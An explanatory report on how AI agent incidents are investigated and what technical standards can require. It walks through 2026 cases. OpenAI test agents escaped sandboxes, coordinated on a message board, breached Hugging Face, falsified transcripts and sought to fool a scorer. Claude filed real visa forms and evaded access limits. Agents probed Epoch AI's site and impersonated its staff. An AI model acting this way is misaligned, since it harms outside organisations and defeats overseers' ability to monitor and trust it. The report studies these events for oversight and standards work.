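# Incident investigation procedures for autonomous AI agents in technical standards

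## What an incident investigation is and what a standard can require of it

An incident investigation establishes what happened, why it happened, and what should change to prevent a recurrence. Airlines, hospitals and factories have long had formal procedures for such investigations. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents now create a need for such procedures too, because they can delete a database, send a payment or expose private data. By December 2026, standards bodies had produced parts of such a procedure: a draft on the contents of incident reports, voluntary practices for responding to incidents, and standards on safe design, logging and transparency.

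In its broad sense, an "incident" is any event involving an AI system that causes harm or could cause it. This includes near misses, which cause no harm or breach but readily could have. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official definitions and finds that they disagree on whether to include events that have not caused harm. The OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has occurred. California's law on frontier models also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring.

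### The parts of an agent

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, divides an agent into several parts. The central part is a language model, which reads text and generates a plan and the next action. Plain-language instructions, usually a system prompt from the developer, give the agent its role and limits. Memory keeps information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools let the agent act, for example by searching the web or writing to a database. Permissions determine which tools it can use and whether it can change data or only read it. Many systems add human approval for risky actions and a log of what the agent did.

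*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws attention to a less visible part of an agent, the scaffolding, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, passes its output to the tools and brings the results back. Faults in this code can also contribute to an incident. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because it never received all the error messages.

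An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. Some systems divide the task among several agents. These may work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as input, or a supervising agent may call specialised sub-agents much as it would call a tool.

### Why a failure spreads over many steps and several organisations

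A conventional program often stops and reports an error, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and carry on. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that makes up an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. Because each later step may look sensible on its own, the symptoms can hide the original fault, according to *FALAT* (2026), a study of tracing failures through agents' logs.

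*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps agents took after the decisive error in 1,140 failed runs. Graduate students in computer science read the runs and marked the step at which the error entered. The median was 48 further steps, and in 28.4% of the runs there were more than 100. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly lodging prices as the total for two nights. Later planning and checking steps reused the wrong figure, and one of them corrected a different mistake in the food and activities budget but left the lodging unchanged. These were benchmark tasks, not real accidents, and the step counts don't show how long the failure took to become visible. Still, an investigator who reads only the last few entries of a log will often miss the error.

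The evidence is also scattered among companies. One firm trains the model, another runs the platform, and others build the application or supply the tools. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, grants it access to data, and an end user types the request. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that none of these parties can see every sign of harm. A deployer may have a complete log of its agent's tool calls but no record of what happened on a supplier's server. IMDA advises organisations to ask outside suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history, and to limit what the agent does if they cannot get these records.

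### Response, reporting, investigation and corrective action

Suppose a purchasing agent opens a web page with hidden text telling it to send customer records to an outside address, and the agent does so. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. The company now has four jobs. Incident response means detecting, containing and recovering from the event. Here, staff notice the transfer, cut off the agent's access and get the service running again. Reporting means sending a structured record of the incident to an authority, a database or the public. Investigation means finding out why the agent obeyed the page, why it could reach customer records that a purchase did not require, and why nothing blocked the transfer. Corrective action means making a change that removes one of those causes.

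One team may do all of these jobs in the same week, so they are easy to confuse, but they can conflict. Wiping the machine and restarting the agent may be the quickest way to recover, but it destroys evidence. A report is also often due before anyone can explain the event. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Act allows 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the harm. They add that under the European Commission's template, the first report only has to give a likely cause, and the definitive root cause goes in the final report.

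Collecting incident reports is not the same as investigating, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that it does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. According to Ezell and colleagues, entries in public incident databases usually leave out sensitive material because submission is voluntary. The missing material includes the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it plans its actions. An investigator would want that text to see how the injection succeeded.

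Several parties may each need to take corrective action. In the purchasing example, the developer could filter incoming text more strictly, and the deployer could block websites known to carry malicious text. Ezell and colleagues treat such measures as complementary.

### The stages of an investigation

Methods differ between industries, but an investigation in any of them passes through roughly the same stages.

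1. Trigger. Somebody decides that an event warrants an investigation. The signal need not come from a machine: in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people and not automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.
2. Preservation of evidence. Investigators secure the activity log, the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. They also need the versions of the model, instructions and permissions in use at the time, and organisational records such as who approved a change.
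3. Reconstruction of the timeline. They merge the records of every party into one sequence, and note where it has gaps.
4. Causal analysis. They look for causal factors: conditions or events without which the incident would not have happened or would have been less severe. Any systematic method for doing this goes by the name of root cause analysis.
5. Findings. They state what they established, on what evidence, and what they could not settle.
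6. Corrective action. Whoever controls each cause changes it.
7. Follow-up. Somebody checks, weeks or months later, that the changes are in place and that they worked.

Real investigations double back. A gap in the timeline sends people looking for more evidence, and a new cause can change the timeline.

Causal analysis is the hardest stage of an investigation when agents are involved. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to identify the root cause as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error nobody repaired, excluding steps that merely carried out an earlier bad instruction. Even with this strict rule, pairs of annotators who read the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. They agreed on which part of the system was responsible 66.1% of the time. Experienced investigators might do better than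 these students, and an investigation usually looks for several contributing causes rather than a single step. Still, these results are a reason not to expect two honest investigators to reach the same conclusion from the same log.

### What a standard is and what it can demand

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. ISO/IEC (2021) define it in similar terms in the drafting rules for their committees. Certain verbs in a standard have fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet without deviation to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission. Drafters keep "must" for obligations from outside the document, such as a law.

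The same drafting rules limit what a standard can require of an investigation. Committees can include only objectively verifiable requirements, and wherever possible they must specify performance and leave the design open. In the ISO/IEC example, a standard for a table should set criteria for stability and strength rather than require four wooden legs. The performance wanted from an investigation is a correct account of the cause, but there is no ready test for that, so a clause such as "the investigator shall identify the root cause" would be hard to check. An auditor could easily check a clause that required the investigator to keep the full log, list the candidate causes and record the evidence for and against each. That clause prescribes a process, and a careful process can still reach a wrong answer. The drafting rules accept process requirements where a field needs them, and investigation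 looks like such a field.

Several organisations write documents of this kind. The members of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, first met in April 2018 and has formal links with more than 80 other committees and organisations, according to its parent committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). SC 42 also cooperates with JTC 21, the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies whose standards often support EU law. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes its own standards. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency, and much of its output is voluntary guidance, including its practices for responding to AI incidents.

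AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six broad stages that standards bodies share, though the details vary. The ISO and IEC version below comes from the 2026 edition of their procedural rules. "Participating members" are the national bodies that are active in a committee.

| Stage | Document | What moves it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee turns the idea into a proposal within 24 months |
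| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of participating members voting approve, and at least four or five of them name experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | The working group reaches consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the chair judges whether consensus exists |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | In a 12-week vote, two-thirds of participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
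| Approval | Final draft | A six-week vote passes on the same thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes |

Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest, and it need not be unanimous. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed ISO/IEC 25870, a draft on the data that AI incident reports should contain, at stage 20.00, which ISO's *Stage codes* defines as the start of the preparatory stage. For a subject still in development, committees can instead publish a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements and needs fewer rounds of voting. Because agents change quickly, that route may suit investigation procedures better than the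 full process.

### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but legislation or a contract can create that obligation by referring to it, according to ISO/IEC's drafting rules. The EU does this with harmonised standards, and a product that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A bank could do it privately by refusing to buy an agent from any vendor that does not follow a given investigation procedure. Audits work similarly, since customers or regulators can ask for a certificate, and ISO/IEC (2026) publish guidance on writing requirements that an assessor can check.

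Even the optional parts of a standard can count against a company. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warn that judges and contract partners may expect a company to have known and followed these parts. They advise committees to decide clearly whether something is a requirement and to consider dropping it if it is not.

The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root cause analysis of serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025 that the EU had not yet described how to carry out this analysis or what information to use. A standard could specify both, but there is no agreement on what it should build on.

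One view is that incident investigation for AI agents should extend cybersecurity incident response, because security teams already have the staff and routines for dealing with harmful events on computer systems. Another is that it should build on safety engineering, whose standards already cover how to analyse hazards and failures in machines. Some people would first settle a common report format, because incidents are hard to compare when organisations record them differently. Others think that agents fail in ways the older methods do not capture well, and want a method designed for finding the causes of agent failures. Many people hold more than one of these views.

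## Three agent incidents of 2026 and how they were investigated

Three incidents from 2026 show what evidence people investigating agents have had. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live State Department website. The same month, agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group. The Hugging Face breach has by far the fullest public record.

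### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computer environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes, which they also used as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production workers that serve the company's datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this was the work of a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant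 to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which it announced on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and determined that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the announcement, but only as a customer checking on its own data.

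On 19 July a security monitor at OpenAI raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Responders following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI reports that it concluded only then that its agents were probably involved. This was nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

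Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but no suspect, and OpenAI, which had the suspects, didn't know there was a victim. Matching the attack to the suspects depended on files that responders had copied before removing them from the storage account. Without those copies, the link would have been harder to make.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to catch the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were passing notes through the package service, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the service offline, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They preserved its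 storage, revoked the credentials, rebuilt the service with the known weaknesses blocked, and told the vendor. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and they soon found another flaw in the service to exploit.

The work of 5 and 6 July amounted to a small investigation that stopped at the technical cause. Responders closed the hole without establishing why the agents were looking for holes or what they were telling one another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

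### Two accounts of the same breach

OpenAI ran its own investigation with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, which it asked to validate key findings. It also let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

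The three researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are the activity logs of single agent runs, with the agents' raw chains of thought. From these they estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. At first they thought a label that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a phase of work. Only on the third visit did they learn that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been directing many of the others.

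OpenAI set the terms of METR's work and limited the period under study to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier episodes in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were also out of scope. The company could redact any non-public information, and it capped the number of raw chain-of-thought excerpts at thirty. METR took no payment, though it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000, and it states that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The researchers also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Under these terms, METR's work is a good check on what the agents did but a much weaker one on what OpenAI's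 staff did.

OpenAI blames the agents' behaviour on an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept going for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The evidence that impossible tasks contributed is strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason.

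OpenAI then examined earlier training, which the July logs did not cover. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden copy, submitted it as its own work and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways more often as one training run went on.

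OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. By its account, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR's account explains more, since agents that could already generate the answers had little reason to steal them. The motive also matters for choosing a remedy. Restricting access to the solutions would not have stopped agents that wanted to learn about the scorer, whereas removing the impossible tasks would have weakened both motives. The METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims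 was outside their scope.

The logs are also in some doubt. Agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. For example, a displayed command might differ from the one that ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read, or if the two teams counted different things. METR's researchers also had far too much text to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

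Unlike an air crash investigator, OpenAI could run the models again under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, it gave them the instructions and supporting software that it uses in Codex, its commercial coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is good evidence that the stripped-down test setup was a causal factor. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim deserves more caution, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to the incident, so it ought to do well on that incident.

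As immediate measures, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the package service from the research sandboxes and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. Longer-term measures include stronger isolation and monitoring of chains of thought in training and testing. Staff are also expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also writing down who has the authority to stop a test, which is directly relevant to the decision of 27 June. METR could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, and OpenAI was still reviewing its own response when it published.

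### The visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude, the company's model. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its web tool. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

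Press reports revealed much of the rest. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said the model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form. The department processed none of them. All 20 were incomplete, according to a New York Times article quoted by Willison (2026). Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

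Anthropic found these events itself, but only about four months after the first visa application. It came across the false tip in late September while re-checking test results, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The White House also said the incidents as a whole were discovered in that period. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, a week or two after the discovery. The Philadelphia police called the delay in telling them unacceptable.

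Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but the recipients of the tip and the visa form had little chance of starting an investigation. The tip had no contact details and was marked as spam. The State Department routinely sees incomplete visa forms, and nothing about one suggests that an AI agent was involved. The useful evidence for incidents like these two is in the tester's own transcripts, and someone has to decide to search them.

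An investigation can miss incidents if its search leaves out relevant transcripts, as Anthropic had learned a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth case, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found no other case as severe, but this did not rule out milder ones. Anthropic regards the actions it disclosed in October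 as much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

Anthropic produced the October report itself, but for the four security cases it signed an agreement with METR that was broader than OpenAI's. Anthropic says the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, includes transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information.

Anthropic names two main causes for the October cases, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Claude worked around obstacles to finishing its tasks when it should have stopped, and the tasks were worded unclearly. Some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so better wording in tests won't be enough. Cross (2026),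 in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports a more specific trigger, which is that the practice environments had failed to load. This report comes from a minor news site and needs confirmation. If it is right, the visa applications began much as the Hugging Face breach did, with an agent facing a task it could not complete in the intended way.

The parties disagreed about how serious the events were. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. The State Department official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. The White House task force on AI referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It told all AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues point out, named no penalty. If a procedure had required an investigation only above a set level of severity, the decision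 to investigate would have depended on who rated the events.

Anthropic's main immediate change was to cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could verify its security and monitoring measures. This contains the problem, but the company will want to test agents on the real web again at some point. The cutoff also doesn't reduce the model's persistence, for which Anthropic relies on training and automated filters called classifiers.

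### The probing of Epoch AI's website

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 that involved Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an outside company's alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The agents reached no private data, so in terms of data these were near misses. The impersonation is harder to classify because it wrongs the people impersonated even if no data leaks.

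In this case, the target and the tester each hold part of the evidence. A website's owner can see the incoming requests, but the reasons for them are in the transcripts and task instructions, which the tester would normally hold. Because there were three events, an investigator would also want to find out early what each organisation knew after the first and whether anyone paused the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, has reported a similar problem. In its *Incident Report*, it disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. It published a full technical report alongside the announcement.

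### The three cases compared

| | Hugging Face | State Department | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its agents nine days after they first ran code there | Anthropic, in late September, about four months after the first form | Three events in October 2026 |
| Evidence | Over 17,000 events at Hugging Face; over 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI | Anthropic's test results; 20 incomplete forms | Probing of the site and impersonation of staff |
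| Investigator | Hugging Face; OpenAI with CrowdStrike; METR with Redwood Research | Anthropic | Epoch AI |
| Causes found | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, software flaws, reduced safeguards | Persistence, unclear task wording | Traced to agents in an outside alignment evaluation |
| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July; two full reports on 26 August | Anthropic's report on 9 October, with organisations unnamed | Epoch AI's incident report |

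All three cases arose in testing, although the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach first appeared in training runs in May, and Anthropic's October report also covers internal use of Claude. Testing probably makes investigation easier. OpenAI could hand over complete transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and could rerun its models to check a suspected cause. A bank whose purchasing agent had misbehaved could seldom do either, because the model and much of the record would belong to its suppliers. But the tests ran with reduced safeguards or, in the visa case, on tasks that may have been badly specified, so the causes found here may differ from the main causes in ordinary use.

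All three incidents came to light because an organisation chose to disclose them, though in the Hugging Face and Epoch AI cases the target also published its own account. Other incidents of 2026 came to light differently. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 posts by agents on a small German volunteer wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the researchers believe OpenAI had noticed the activity and kept quiet. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, used a web security service's public records to trace agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incidents previously reported. Willison notes that the Wikimedia Foundation also looked for such activity and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents. The disclosed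 cases therefore come disproportionately from organisations that search their records and publish what they find, and cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

No common procedure governed the three investigations. The US practices for responding to AI incidents appeared only in October, after OpenAI had finished its report. OpenAI published a timeline accurate to the minute, while Anthropic sorted events by type and left out the names. METR had six days at one company and at least eight weeks at the other. Without agreed definitions, even detection time is hard to compare. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took nine days to make the connection if counted from the first code its agents ran there, twelve days if counted from their return to the internet on 8 July, or three months if counted from 20 April, when an agent first left a file of its own on the package service.

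## The case for building on cybersecurity incident response

The case for extending cybersecurity incident response to AI agents is that security teams already have procedures, training and forensic methods. Their procedures are old and well used. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance on incident response back to 1991. Training is available to their staff, some of it free. For example, *Incident Response Training*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives government employees and contractors practice on simulated networks. Security teams also use digital forensics to recover evidence from computers without altering it, and to show later that nobody else has altered it.

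Cybersecurity incident response extends fairly easily to AI agents because, in one respect, an agent is ordinary software with credentials. It reaches a database or payment system through an account, key or token, and that system usually records its requests. Investigators can trace those requests and stop the agent by revoking its credentials, much as they would with an intruder.

Robert Saul, who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, argued for this approach at a NIST workshop in May 2026. In his abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, he writes that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline" but the same planning cycle with new assets and new kinds of failure. He accepts that every phase needs rethinking. Responders may have to choose between stopping an agent in the middle of a task, restoring an earlier version of the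 model, and cutting off a knowledge base that other systems depend on. They will also need machine learning engineers, who may never have taken part in a response. Microsoft also writes, in a post on AI incidents, that most of the fundamentals still apply, but that many teams are still developing the skills and data collection they need.

The Hugging Face breach supports this view. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack with security methods, and OpenAI's security responders copied the files that later linked the attack to its agents. But these methods were made for computer intrusions like that one. The visa applications are a harder test because an agent submitted them through a public form.

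### The standards that security teams already use

NIST's main guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61, first published in 2004 to help organisations set up response teams. The current version, revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, which NIST finalised in April 2025. The previous edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Revision 3 instead groups its recommendations under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. The functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, and NIST (2025) considers all six vital to incident response.

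Each function breaks down into outcomes, each with a code that other documents can cite. Several outcomes under Respond call for investigators to establish what happened and its root cause, record their own actions, and preserve the integrity and provenance of incident data. The framework does not specify how to do this, and Revision 3 also omits most step-by-step instructions, on the grounds that the details change too often for a fixed document.

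Three international standards supply more of the procedure. The multi-part ISO/IEC 27035 covers incident management, from planning through detection, assessment and response to learning lessons. ISO/IEC 27037 explains how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve digital evidence. Under this standard, evidence handlers should document and justify their actions and use methods that someone else could repeat with the same result. ISO/IEC 27043 sets out an idealised sequence of investigation processes, from preparation before any incident, through first response and acquiring evidence, to analysis and closing the case.

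None of the three depends on a particular industry, and a committee writing a standard for agents could probably adopt much of their text on preserving and documenting evidence. It would need to take more care with repeatability, which in ISO/IEC 27037 applies to the handling of evidence. Two examiners who copy the same disk should end up with identical copies, even if the event recorded on it can't be reproduced. An event involving a language model may not be reproducible, because, as Microsoft points out, a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow.

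### The ten Key Practices

In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face breach, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA extended this line of guidance to what they call control incidents. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current name for all AI.)

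| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and stop unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and reinforce containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

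The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It says only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, but NSA (2026), in its press release, strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt them. A bank with a purchasing agent could follow some of the advice, such as limiting the agent's access. But the advice to block channels for copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is of little use to a company that rents its model from a supplier.

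Practice 1 shows how much of the guidance comes from ordinary security. Nine of its ten parts cite the Cybersecurity Framework or other existing guidance. Their advice includes giving an agent only the access its task requires, routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expecting it to find and exploit weaknesses often. The tenth part, which has no citation, advises giving agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits. One missing citation proves little, but this advice is important because Anthropic named unclear task wording as one of the two main causes of its October cases.

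Practice 2 covers people and organisation. It includes drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators.

Practice 5, on evidence, is the most relevant to investigation. It comes first in the Respond stage, before shutdown, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) presents the two as successive steps. This order makes sense because a shutdown can erase evidence. It isn't strict, though, because NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to apply the practices throughout an incident, and under practice 1, organisations should also have a way to block or terminate agents rapidly.

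Placing practice 5 within Respond also has a drawback. Responders analyse evidence to decide what to shut down and how far the damage extends, and need answers within hours. An investigator may need weeks, and may have to examine training, task design and managers' decisions. None of the ten headings refers to causes, findings or corrective action, although strengthening containment under practice 7 is one kind of corrective action.

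OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July 2026 roughly matched the headings of practices 5 to 7, but it did not establish why the agents were looking for a way out, and they soon regained internet access.

The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work. For now, they tell each organisation in practice 2 to establish its own criteria and scores, and they add that some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. As the dispute over Anthropic's October cases suggests, a developer that scores its own incidents can in good faith rate one too low to need much investigation. The agencies also leave to future work the use of AI systems to test the defences of critical systems by attacking them.

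### What NIST plans to do next

NIST held its workshop on 14 May 2026, under a White House plan for it to bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in their opening talk, *AI Incident Management*. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as model theft or prompt injection, and the second covers harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of an AI system. They planned to update cybersecurity guidance for the first category and make separate recommendations for the second.

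NIST's staff accepted only part of the argument for building on security. Nelson, a co-author of revision 3, told the same workshop that SP 800-61 is for cybersecurity incidents. He said that in such an incident AI can be the victim, help to deceive someone, or make an attacker or a defender more effective. An agent that breaks into another company with no attacker behind it, as agents at OpenAI did to Hugging Face two months later, does not clearly fit any of these roles.

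The two categories are also hard to separate in practice. The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack from the victim's side and a malfunction from OpenAI's. In other cases, nobody knows the category at the start. If a purchasing agent sends out customer records, it may have followed instructions that an attacker hid on a web page, or it may have malfunctioned without any such instructions. The Key Practices make the same distinction, since they count actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed. The investigator has to find an injection, or rule one out, before knowing which guidance applies. This is a good argument for a single procedure for preserving evidence and building the timeline, even if the later steps differ.

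NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting document, Internal Report 8621, in November. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere had taken part. The report covers both attacks and unintended actions, and finds gaps in how organisations prepare and respond. NIST's future work includes updating SP 800-61 and possibly producing new resources for model developers. It also includes monitoring, sharing information about incidents, collecting evidence, and dividing responsibility more clearly among developers, deployers and users. Investigation procedures depend most on the last two.

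Other organisations have published guidance ahead of NIST. *AI Incident Response* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, covers types of AI incident, a response plan, staff roles and playbooks (prepared instructions for particular situations). In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) aims to connect security response with AI response. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, has found that few organisations are prepared for AI failures. In one of its exercises, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that has assessed whether a politically explosive video is genuine. The scenario involves no intruder, and a security team might not hear of it.

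NIST's broader framework for AI risk seems unlikely to supply an investigation procedure. NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December 2026, open for comment until 8 February 2027. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the 2023 structure of four functions and 72 subcategories, adds a focus on agents and clarifies organisations' roles, but it mentions no new provisions on incidents. Under the 2023 version, organisations should already follow and document incident response processes and inform affected communities, but there is no guidance on how to investigate.

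### When nobody broke in

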